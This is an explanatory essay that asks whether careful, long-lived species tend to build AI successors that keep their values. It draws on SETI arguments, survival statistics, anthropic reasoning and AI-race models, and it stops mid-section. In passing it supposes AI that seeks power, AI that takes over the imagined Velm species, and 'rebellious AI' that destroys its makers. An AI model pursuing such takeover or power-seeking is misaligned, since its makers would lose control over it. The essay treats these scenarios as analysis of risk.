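# Are cautious, long-surviving species more likely to build aligned AI successors?

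## What is the argument that careful survivors build faithful AI?

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the attempt to detect other technological civilizations, mostly by listening for radio signals. It has found none. With no examples to study, SETI researchers reason from general principles about what such civilizations would be like. One argument that has lasted for half a century is that a civilization that has held dangerous technology for a very long time cannot be the sort that destroys itself, so it is probably peaceful. Some of the same people expect very old civilizations to consist of machines. These two expectations are hard to reconcile, because a peaceful species could build a machine that shares none of its restraint. They would be compatible if careful species tended to build machines that keep their makers' values.

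### The peaceful survivor

The best-known version of the principle comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who described humanity as passing through a technological adolescence, the period in which a species can destroy itself with its own technology but has not yet made itself safe. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, he counted national antagonisms, nuclear arsenals, growing populations and unintended damage to the environment among the dangers. He argued that a radio message from another star would be good news even before anyone decoded it, because its senders must have survived the same period.

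In *Cosmos*, Sagan (1980) used the Drake equation to estimate how many civilizations exist in the Galaxy. The equation multiplies the number of stars by a series of fractions, the last of which reflects how long a civilization lasts. Sagan calculated that if one civilization in a hundred survives its adolescence and then lives on for geological ages, the Galaxy holds about ten million of them. The book also includes invented encyclopedia entries, in which humanity has a 40 percent chance of surviving the next century, a society called "We Who Survived" has 80 percent, and an ancient interstellar civilization has 99 percent per million years. (In the television episode *Who Speaks for Earth?* (1980), humanity's chance is under 1 percent.) These figures are only illustrative, but they fit Sagan's view that civilizations that survive their adolescence become very safe.

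Sagan makes the claim about peace when he imagines an advanced civilization arriving in the solar system. He sees no reason to worry about its intentions, both because its technology would be so far ahead that humans could do nothing anyway and because its long survival probably means "they have learned to live with themselves and others."

This argument relies on a selection effect, a difference between a group and its survivors that arises because some members were more likely to drop out. If aggressive species destroy themselves more often, old species will be less aggressive on average than young ones, even if no species improves. But Sagan's phrase is broader than this effect supports. Survival on one planet depends on how a species' nations and factions treat each other when each can hurt the rest. It does not obviously depend on how they would treat strangers who cannot fight back,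 and Sagan had just pointed out that humans could not.

There is a solid argument for one filter of this kind, which is that a lasting civilization must have limited its numbers. Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, considered a population that grows by 2 percent a year and colonizes space at the speed of light. Within about 500 years, it fills every habitable planet it can reach to Earth's present density, and growth has to slow. This holds for any planet and any biology, because exponential growth eventually outpaces the volume of an expanding sphere. Nobody has shown with the same generality that aggression must be fatal.

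Later writers have tried to connect peace within a species to peace toward others. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) argues that superior technology combined with inferior morals is unstable and ends in self-destruction, perhaps within a hundred thousand to a million years. It then asks whether beings who have learned to coexist might extend their benevolence to other planets, but does not claim that they would, which seems about right. Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, proposes that a species that settles other stars loses control of its colonies, has to live with them as equals, and so joins a network of collective defence in which hostile civilizations are rare anomalies. This mechanism depends on nearly every civilization having neighbours strong enough to matter.

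Some writers have doubted Sagan's generalization. The astronomer and novelist David Brin, in Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), observed that it had a clear moral and political purpose and also conveniently lowered the number of civilizations whose silence needed explaining. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) objects that all living things have presumably evolved to compete for scarce resources. Sagan himself grew more guarded. In a 1993 magazine article, *the search for signals from space*, he reassured readers that malevolent aliens, "should they exist," could not find Earth merely because people listened. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he credited luck as well as prudence for survival, in a passage reproduced in Stafforini's *fermi paradox*. Some civilizations, he wrote, set limits on what may be done and pass safely through, while others, "not so lucky or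 so prudent," perish.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, applied Sagan's phrase to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to the aliens. She answers, "how did you survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself?" Amodei presents powerful AI as humanity's own rite of passage, one that will "test who we are as a species," and doubts whether existing social, political and technological systems are mature enough for it. The essay then discusses five kinds of risk, beginning with the chance that AI systems act on goals of their own.

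Amodei's view of the technical problem is compatible with the idea that mature species get well-behaved machines, though he does not claim this himself. He compares training an AI to growing something rather than building it, and he regards machines with bad goals as a real risk, neither inevitable nor trivial to address. If he is right, how a species behaves while it builds AI could affect how that AI turns out.

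### Why an old civilization might be a machine

Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy who became NASA's chief historian, argued in *Cultural evolution, the postbiological universe and SETI* (2003) that the universe may be "postbiological," meaning that most of its intelligence is artificial. He based this on the likely ages of technological civilizations and on the importance of cultural evolution, which is change through learning and invention instead of genes.

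The argument from age rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a species takes 300 years to get from radio to machines that can run its affairs, and its civilization lasts a million years. Anyone who comes across the civilization at a random moment has a 0.03 percent chance of finding it still in its biological phase. If the transition took 3,000 years, the chance would still be only 0.3 percent.

The argument from culture is looser. It relies on what Dick called the intelligence principle, which Encyclopedia.pub quotes as "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." Machines improve faster than biological brains, so they eventually surpass brains. This assumes that improvement is inevitable, but a species might decide against it. Dick conceded in a popular article that the case lacks deductive rigour, adding that the case for extraterrestrials lacks it too. He objected,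 including in *The Postbiological Universe* (2006), that SETI programmes assume beings far older than humanity yet still biological.

A successor here means the AI, or society of AIs, that comes to decide a civilization's future, whether or not its makers would be pleased with it. The roboticist Hans Moravec seems to have had an unplanned succession in mind when he foresaw humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny," in a line from Dick's paper that Universe Today quotes.

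### Where the inference breaks, and a proposed repair

Dick's expectation exposes a gap in Sagan's. Sagan's filter acts on the species that held the weapons. If Dick is right, something that species made will be in charge a million years later, and it may not have gone through the filter at all.

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It is the standard reply to filling the gap in the argument by assuming that great intelligence brings good values. Skill at planning, inventing and predicting is equally useful for curing disease and for covering planets with solar panels, and having that skill does not itself create a preference for curing disease. In SETI research, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) reaches a similar view by a different argument,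 holding that advanced civilizations need not share values and that rational AI may sharpen their differences.

An arbitrary goal could cause trouble without being hostile. Amodei describes the familiar argument that power helps with nearly every goal, so systems trained on many tasks may learn to seek it. He thinks its proponents mistake a conceptual argument for a proof, and he is right that it doesn't establish what trained systems will do. But it still gives us reason not to assume that a machine indifferent to living things would leave them alone.

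The same caution applies to the orthogonality thesis. It is a claim about which minds are possible, not which ones a species is likely to build, and builders do not choose goals at random. The thesis does imply that a peaceful species will not automatically build benevolent machines, so there must be some way for its values to be passed on to them.

That something is usually called alignment. An aligned successor pursues what its makers value, or would value on reflection. "Faithful" is a fair synonym. Alignment is a relation between a machine and its makers, so it doesn't guarantee that the machine will treat anyone else well, and the aligned successor of a species of conquerors would also conquer.

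The carry-over claim is that the traits that keep a species from destroying itself with other technologies, such as bombs or engineered plagues, also make it more likely to build aligned AI. The same traits may lead it to test an AI properly, wait when the tests look bad, and stop anyone from rushing ahead. If the claim holds, Sagan's filter affects AI indirectly, through the habits of the people who build it.

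Brin updated Sagan's list of catastrophes to include nanotech plagues, runaway synthetic biology and "rebellious AI". The last raises a problem Sagan did not have to face, because an AI that wipes out its makers remains after they are gone, while a plague or nuclear war that wipes out a species leaves an empty planet. From a few hundred light-years away, the AI's planet looks like one whose civilization survived, so a civilization's age and activity no longer show that its founders survived.

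### The argument in four links

Stated in full, the argument runs:

1. Long survival indicates care. Among species that have held self-destructive technology for centuries or more, careful ones are more common than they were at the start.
2. Care raises the chance of alignment. A careful species is more likely than a careless one to build a successor that keeps its values.
3. Careful species' successors are well represented among the successors that exist and spread.
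4. An aligned successor of a peaceful species is itself peaceful.

Each link in the argument is a tendency, and the effect weakens as the links are combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all species are careful when they enter technological adolescence, and that 60 percent of the careful ones survive it, compared with 20 percent of the careless. Three quarters of the survivors are then careful. If careful species align their AI 40 percent of the time and careless ones 20 percent, 35 percent of the survivors that build AI end up with an aligned successor. If survival did not depend on care, the figure would be 30 percent. In this example, care triples the chance of survival and doubles the chance of alignment, but together these effects raise the share of survivors with aligned successors by only five percentage points.

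So one can accept the first two links and still think the effect is small. The swamping objection is the stronger claim that the difficulty of alignment, or plain luck, matters so much to the outcome that a species' traits make little difference. The third link could also undo the gain by itself, if careful species' successors stayed at home while the others spread through the Galaxy. Ćirković (2008) argued in *Against the Empire* that advanced civilizations in general are more likely to perfect what they have in a compact space than to expand, but whether that applies equally to the careful and the reckless is a separate question.

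Little has been written on the whole chain, and different literatures cover its four links. SETI writers have worked on the first and, when they discuss contact, on something like the fourth. Alignment research bears on the second, nearly always with one species in mind, although the alignment researcher Nate Soares has estimated how many alien species would fail at it. The third comes up mostly in the debate over why we have found no sign of aliens. The vocabulary is imprecise as a result. SETI writers use "mature," "advanced" and "benevolent" to cover many traits at once, and the four links do not all depend on the same ones.

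### Four traits that can come apart

The Velm are an imaginary species living in thousands of independent towns around a shallow sea. They hate violence and have not fought one another in ten thousand years. They are also careful, meaning they will delay, test or forgo a risky step because the possible loss is irreversible. For example, a town will put off a new chemical process for a generation if it might poison the water.

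They have very little institutional competence, which is a society's ability to notice dangers, agree on a response and sustain it. No town may inspect another, and every agreement lapses once anyone stops keeping it. They also have no benevolence towards outsiders, and other living things do not matter to them.

Now the Velm learn how to build AI. Nearly every town decides to wait, but one small town convinces itself that its design is safe and goes ahead. Its AI is not aligned, and within a few years it is running everything. The towns that waited had no way to stop this. They may have survived until then because none of their earlier inventions could spread beyond the town that made it.

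Suppose instead that the small town's design happens to work. The successor is aligned and keeps the peace among the Velm permanently. When it reaches an inhabited planet, it mines it, because its makers would have done the same. The Velm had only been peaceful towards each other, because they had never met anyone else.

Benevolence would have helped the inhabitants, but it does not guarantee peace either. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) allowed that even aliens who give everyone's interests equal weight might harm humanity. Such aliens could use force to protect others from a species they judged dangerous.

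## Does long survival show that a species is careful?

In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) built life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty, meaning how prone each one is to die at a given age. The frail tend to die first, so people still alive at ninety are disproportionately the less frail members of their generation. Anyone who overlooks this will underestimate how fast individuals age.

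Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, showed how misleading the effect can be. The rate at which released convicts reoffend falls over the years, and this can happen even if none of them reform. Suppose 80 percent are incorrigible and reoffend at a rate of 6 percent a year, the other 20 percent reoffend at 1 percent, and neither rate changes. Among those who have not yet reoffended, the overall rate starts at 5 percent and falls to about 1.4 percent after 75 years, because the incorrigible drop out of the group faster.

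The selection effect in Sagan's argument works the same way, and a simple calculation shows how strong it could be.

### Sorting the careful from the reckless

Suppose half of all species are careful and half are reckless. The hazard rate is the chance of self-destruction per unit of time, for a species that has survived so far. Let it be 5 percent a century for careful species and 40 percent for reckless ones, and let neither figure change. Bayes' rule then gives the careful share of the survivors after n centuries:

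P(careful | survived n centuries) = (0.5 × 0.95ⁿ) / (0.5 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.60ⁿ)

The numerator is the fraction of all species that are careful and still alive, and the denominator is the fraction of all species that are still alive, whether careful or not.

| Centuries survived | Species still alive | Careful share of survivors | Average hazard in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 22.5% |
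| 1 | 78% | 61% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 63% | 71% | 15% |
| 5 | 43% | 91% | 8% |
| 10 | 30% | 99% | 5% |

Surviving one century is weak evidence that a species is careful, because most reckless species survive it too. Each century survived multiplies the odds that a species is careful by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so it takes several centuries to be confident. Humanity has had nuclear weapons since 1945. If we knew nothing else about a species, a record of that length would raise the chance that it is careful from 50 percent to 59 percent.

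The answer also depends on the starting figures, which are invented. If only one species in a hundred is careful at the outset, the careful share is 9 percent after five centuries and 50 percent after ten. The careful share rises quickly only when carelessness is very dangerous. If half the species are careful at the outset but the reckless have a hazard of 10 percent per century instead of 40, the careful share after ten centuries is 63 percent.

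An astronomer who detects a civilization without knowing its age still has some reason to think it is careful. *Contact Inequality* (2020) argues more generally that long-lived civilizations make up a disproportionate share of those anyone is likely to meet, because they are around for longer. In the example above, a careful species lasts 20 centuries on average and a reckless one lasts 2.5. If both kinds arise equally often and at a steady rate, 89 percent of the species alive at any moment are careful.

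Luck is not a serious explanation for the ancient civilizations that Sagan imagined. At a constant risk of 5 percent a century, the chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 10²²³. A civilization that old must have faced a far lower risk for nearly all of its history, perhaps because it learned, or because it spread over so many planets that no one disaster could reach them all. Its age is therefore evidence that something lasting protected it, but not necessarily that it was careful.

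### Luck, safe planets and slow inventors

Luck can explain a species' survival over a century or two, and Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks it explains humanity's. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humans have not drawn one yet, and Bostrom gives their technology policy no credit for this, writing that "We have just been lucky."

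His main example is a history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, governments could have tried to ban the physics, but others would have rediscovered it, and hundreds of the world's billions of people would have been willing to destroy a city. Humans would probably have lost their civilization, even with the same character they have now.

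Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably cooperate to solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

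Physics is the same everywhere, so if glass and a battery cannot set off a nuclear explosion on Earth, they cannot do so anywhere else. This limits how much safer one planet can be than another. But planets can differ in their ores, how easily disease spreads among their inhabitants, and the order in which their scientists make discoveries.

If the hazard a species faces depends only on its planet and not on its character, survival is no evidence of care, however long it lasts. For example, half of all planets could be gentle, with a hazard of 5 percent a century, and half harsh, with a hazard of 40 percent, with careful and reckless species equally common on both. After ten centuries, 99 percent of the survivors would live on gentle planets. Half of all survivors would be careful, the same share as at the start, because careful and reckless species were equally likely to survive.

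Long survival is probably some evidence that a species is careful, but surviving even longer may add little to it. Suppose half of all species start out careful, and half of each group live on gentle planets and half on harsh ones. Suppose also that care halves the hazard, from 4 to 2 percent a century on gentle planets and from 40 to 20 percent on harsh ones. After five centuries, 58 percent of survivors are careful, and after ten the figure is still 58 percent. The share stops rising because nearly every species on a harsh planet has died out, and those on gentle planets face too little danger for care to make much difference.

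An observer who knew which planets were harsh and which were gentle would learn more. Among ten-century survivors in this example, 95 percent of those on harsh planets are careful, compared with 55 percent of those on gentle ones. Vaupel and Yashin describe a related pattern in human mortality, in which a disadvantaged population can have lower death rates in old age than an advantaged one because its frailer members died young. So long survival is good evidence of care only if we have independent reason to think the species was in danger.

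Even on a dangerous planet, a species may survive for reasons other than care. Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, narrowing the range of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. The other two are forms of institutional competence, and a frightened or brutal government could have both.

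Which traits help depends on the danger. If bombs are easy to make, a few hundred destructive people are enough to cause a catastrophe, and everyone else's caution helps little unless they can stop those few. If the side that strikes first in a nuclear war escapes unharmed, two cautious governments might attack out of fear of each other. If the danger comes from millions of small acts, such as burning fuel on a planet whose climate is much more sensitive than Earth's, each person's restraint achieves almost nothing unless the others join in.

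A species can also face dangers that nobody foresees. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom notes that the Manhattan Project had earlier relied on a calculation to rule out a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. If that calculation had been wrong instead, the first nuclear test, in 1945, would have killed everyone.

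A careful species would check such calculations more thoroughly, and this is the case in which care most clearly helps. But care can fail when rival groups don't trust each other. Bostrom considers what would have happened if the physicists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. He thinks they would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

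A species can also survive for a long time because it invents slowly. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, which suggests counting draws instead of years. A species that makes one dangerous invention every five centuries makes only two in a thousand years. If each such invention has a 40 percent chance of destroying a reckless species, 36 percent of reckless species survive ten centuries at that rate, compared with 0.6 percent at one invention a century. But some species may be slow because they are cautious about new technology, so this explanation does not entirely exclude care.

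Collapse can also slow a species down. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilizations that run down their resources, collapse and recover, while also facing an existential hazard. A species that keeps falling back to farming may have a long history but spend little of that time with technology that could destroy it. "Long-surviving" therefore has to mean that a species has held such technology for a long time, regardless of its total age.

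### What a survivor can learn from its own record

Any species that studies its own history will find that it has always survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes a species' past a poor guide to its risks. They were mainly concerned with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, but the same reasoning would apply to nuclear war.

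In the paper's example, a huge eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, 45 have one that kills everyone, and 5 have one that leaves survivors. So only 5 of the 55 worlds with people in them, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took that figure as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If the eruption always killed everyone, no surviving world would have one in its past, and the paper concludes that people should then have no confidence in estimates based on history.

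Someone watching from another planet does not seem to have this problem, because they could have seen the disaster and survived to record it. On this view, a distant observer could learn more about humanity from eighty years without a nuclear war than humans can.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that a species can treat its long survival as evidence that deadly catastrophes are rare, even though it could not have observed its own extinction. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, who both want to know how often Earth has deadly eruptions. Jill could have found that Earth had died, and Jack could not. But both know how long Earth has survived and how many eruptions it has had. They differ only in that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on how often deadly eruptions happen. So if Jill can reasonably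 conclude that they are rare, Jack can too.

Thomas traces the factor of 5.5 to base-rate neglect, which means updating on new evidence while forgetting what one already had reason to believe. Survivors tend to have had fewer eruptions than the underlying risk would suggest, but long survival is also evidence that the risk is low, and the two effects cancel out. We can see this by taking the evidence in the other order. A long record with an eruption in one period out of eleven suggests a risk of about 1 in 11 per period. Learning afterwards that none of the eruptions killed everyone does not change that estimate, because for a given number of eruptions, the number that kill everyone depends only on how deadly eruptions are.

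*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies similar reasoning to a man-made danger, the Cold War. SSA is the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they had been picked at random from a larger group of observers. The example starts with equal odds that humanity's chance of surviving was 1 percent or 90 percent. People who find themselves alive afterwards should lower the probability of the first possibility from 50 percent to only 1.1 percent.

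Thomas seems to be right. A species' own record would be weaker evidence for the species than for an outsider only if the two had different information, and Jack and Jill don't. But his argument depends on a disputed view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, which he defended in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021). The wider debate about how to reason from one's own existence also continues. For example, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman defend a method that includes a form of the self-sampling assumption in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026).

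That assumption matters for another piece of evidence, humanity's youth. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) divides civilizations into short-lived ones with few members and long-lived ones with very many. If long-lived civilizations were common, most individuals would live in one that had already lasted a long time. We do not, so *Universal Doomsday* concludes that we should lower our estimate of how many civilizations become long-lived. Thomas rejects this kind of argument. Even if it works, it is evidence about how many species survive for a long time, not about whether those species are careful.

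The outsider has a different problem, which Thomas illustrates with a man who looks for centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. He finds ten, none of whom has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because he chose people who had already reached a hundred. An astronomer who can detect only living civilizations is in much the same position. They can use the table above to work out how many survivors are careful, but they can't check whether its hazards of 5 and 40 percent are right without also knowing about the civilizations that died.

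A species whose technology we detect may not have survived. In a 2021 paper described by Centauri Dreams, Amedeo Balbi and Milan Ćirković point out that signs of technology can outlast the species that made them. The Voyager probes, for example, could drift between the stars for millions of years or more, whatever happens to humanity. Balbi and Ćirković conclude that the signs we are most likely to detect are very long-lived ones, and that many of them may come from extinct civilizations.

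### Models of how long civilizations last

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) models how long a civilization lasts, and separates its technology from its character. E is the number of actors who could end the civilization, and P is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The chance of lasting y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median lifetime is about 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos puts E at about 2 for present-day Earth, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Biotechnology could raise E far above that. About 180,000 people wrote at least five papers involving genetic techniques over a recent eight-year period.

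If a million such actors each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending their civilization, the median civilization lasts about 700 years. After 56,000 years, only one in 10²⁴ is left. Sotos offers this as a possible explanation for why we see no other civilizations.

The model assumes that E and P stay constant, that actors decide independently, and that the first attack is always fatal. It also assumes that all civilizations are identical, which matters most here because it means survivors can't differ from the civilizations that died out. Sotos says that varying P around the same average would only shorten lifetimes. That is true when P varies among actors within one civilization, because a single very dangerous person can destroy it however restrained the others are. Variation between civilizations has the opposite effect. Suppose 1 percent of civilizations have a P a thousand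 times lower than the rest. After 56,000 years, nearly 1 percent of all civilizations survive, instead of one in 10²⁴, and practically every survivor belongs to that safer minority.

A species might survive for a long time because its members are careful or because it has very thorough surveillance. Sotos says it is unknown whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could bring P down to zero. Good defences or a biology that is hard to attack would lower E instead.

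*Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) puts the number of Earth-like habitable planets in the Galaxy at about a million and assumes that each produces a technological civilization once in roughly five billion years. If the average civilization lasted more than about 5,000 years, we should then expect more than one to exist at a time. Since we have found no others, the paper treats 5,000 years as an upper limit on the typical lifetime.

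The limit depends on its assumptions. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million planets plausible, which would put the limit at 50,000 years for the lowest count and 500 for the highest. The limit is also higher if only some planets produce civilizations. They calculate that two civilizations would probably need to last about 100,000 years to find each other, so lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are still compatible with the silence. They stress that their figure is a constraint and not a prediction, and they do not model what ends a civilization.

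The average lifespan can also be short even if a few civilizations last a very long time. If 999 of every 1,000 civilizations last 200 years and one lasts a million, the average is about 1,200 years, well within the limit. So the silence does not rule out long-surviving species, though on the paper's assumptions it suggests that they are rare.

### How much sorting happens before AI

For the carry-over claim, the important period runs from a species' first technology capable of destroying it to its first advanced AI. Once the species hands its affairs to a successor, the civilization's continued survival tests the successor rather than the species that built it.

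No one knows how long this period usually is. Our only case is Earth, where people were building powerful AI within about eighty years of the first atomic bomb. That short gap may not be a fluke, since the bomb and the transistor both came out of early twentieth-century physics. But a species on a planet with little usable uranium might get computers long before it gets any weapon that could destroy it. In that case, such weapons would not have weeded out careless species before they reached AI.

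The share of careful species among those that reach AI depends heavily on the length of the gap. With the hazards in the table, it is 59 percent after eighty years, 80 percent after three centuries, and 99 percent after ten centuries. The earlier example assumed that 40 percent of careful species and 20 percent of reckless ones build aligned successors. At those rates, the share with an aligned successor rises from 30 percent to 32 percent with an eighty-year gap, 36 percent with a gap of three centuries, and 40 percent with a gap of ten centuries, which is about the highest share possible from sorting alone.

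Species may also differ in how long they take to build AI. If reckless species take eighty years and careful ones take three centuries, the careful ones are exposed to their other dangers for much longer. In the example, 14 percent of the careful species destroy themselves before they build AI. Careful species then make up 56 percent of those that build it, slightly less than if every species had taken eighty years.

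## Why would care help with aligning AI?

Taking longer to build AI makes sense for a careful species only if the delay leads to better AI. For that to happen, the way people build AI must affect how it turns out.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that he asserts it without arguing for it. The complaint is fair, but the carry-over claim needs less than Amodei believes, since it requires only that good conduct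 make misalignment less likely, not that it make AI safe.

### Time to finish the work

The simplest reason is that alignment research takes time, and rivals who are racing each other may not wait for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. Officials who fear falling behind might even accept a double-digit chance of losing control of their AI. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the advantages of reliable products can push even competing developers towards safety.

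In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when rivals would hold back without being forced to. In their model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which roughly means letting safety keep up.

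Suppose profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both firms raced, and by 4 percent if both kept pace with safety. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off pacing once that risk exceeds 6 percent a year, the growth they give up. But each might still gain by pulling ahead while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low, and that racing is no longer an equilibrium when the danger is high enough. In between, firms that expect each other to race will race, and firms that expect restraint can pace.

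In this model, firms can sustain pacing more easily when they are more patient. Concern for the harm a disaster does to others, which the firms lack, would also help. Both traits are close to what care means here. A species' history probably matters most in the middle range, because two factions that have kept agreements for centuries have good reason to expect restraint from each other. But the gap between careful and reckless species narrows if the danger is great enough and everyone can see it, because even selfish firms in the model then slow down.

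A cautious temperament may matter less than the competition people face. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between a safe option, which moved them one step forward, and an unsafe one, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid more. Unsafe choices added to the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The data supported neither of the researchers' predictions, that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. People chose the unsafe option more often after their rival had done so, and also when they had fallen behind.

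The pattern involving rivals came from exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than a confirmed prediction. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who fear a disaster for everyone. Still, the pattern suggests that a species of cautious individuals could race if its institutions made them rivals.

The current AI race leaves little time for care. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so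 would probably require an agreement between countries. If he is right, a species without rival powers could easily slow down for that long, because it would not need an agreement that humans can hardly negotiate.

Pausing AI development helps only at the right time, and even a very patient species could pause at the wrong one. Amodei dismissed a 2023 call for a pause as premature because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Pausing too late is dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an AI that is already above the safety threshold continues to pose a risk during the pause until safety catches up.

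Delaying AI also leaves a species exposed to other dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) describes an argument for building AI sooner, which is that an aligned AI could help people survive technologies such as synthetic biology. That argument is much weaker for a careful species. If its risk of extinction is 5 percent a century, it has an 89 percent chance of surviving an extra 220 years, so the wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of alignment from, for example, 35 percent to 40 percent. A reckless species with a risk of 40 percent a century has only about a one in three chance of surviving the same wait, so waiting would have to about triple its chance of alignment to be worthwhile.

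This may be the most direct way that safety from other technologies carries over to AI. A species can take its time building AI if it has its bombs and plagues under control, but it might be right to hurry if it doesn't.

### Agreements that hold

Restraint by one party achieves little if others carry on, as the careful Velm towns found. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause frontier AI together. According to a summary by Fudan University, the company is not relying on a pause of its own because its competitors would overtake it and the pause would achieve much less.

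A species that has controlled nuclear or biological weapons for centuries may already know how to enforce agreements. It may have inspectors whom rival states admit and penalties that even powerful states accept. Inspection is especially valuable for AI because so much of the work can be hidden. Fudenberg and Koh extended their model to firms whose newest systems stay hidden for a time before release. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain pacing.

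However, some species may have avoided war through deterrence, which does not restrain software. A nuclear threat works because the other government has cities and people it does not want to lose. A misaligned AI may have nothing comparable, and if it can copy itself, destroying one copy might achieve nothing. The threat of punishment also does not prevent honest mistakes, because a laboratory that wrongly believes its AI is aligned does not think it is doing anything its rivals should punish.

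Deterrence can still restrain the people who build the software. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI before it succeeds. Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now. So a species used to deterrence would have some experience it could apply to restraining AI developers.

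This reply is incomplete, because sabotage works only against projects that rivals can find, and delaying a project does not solve the problem of aligning an AI. In a 2022 essay, Soares wrote that the spread of advanced AI would be very hard to prevent, and that the most promising solution he had heard of was to use one of the first such systems to stop others from appearing. The builders would have to align that system well enough for the task, and deterrence would not help them do it.

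Deterrence may also weaken as AI improves. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* notes that many commitments between states depend on a repeated game, in which a party that breaks its word can expect sanctions later. A state that expects its AI to make it permanently dominant has little reason to fear those sanctions. A species that keeps agreements only out of fear might therefore break them just when AI becomes powerful enough to matter. A species is more likely to keep its agreements if its members also value them, or if inspectors would notice a violation at once.

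### Tests, bad news and the right to say no

A careful species' caution resembles the way economists treat irreversible investments. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that, in the standard theory, waiting becomes more valuable as the cost of a mistake rises.

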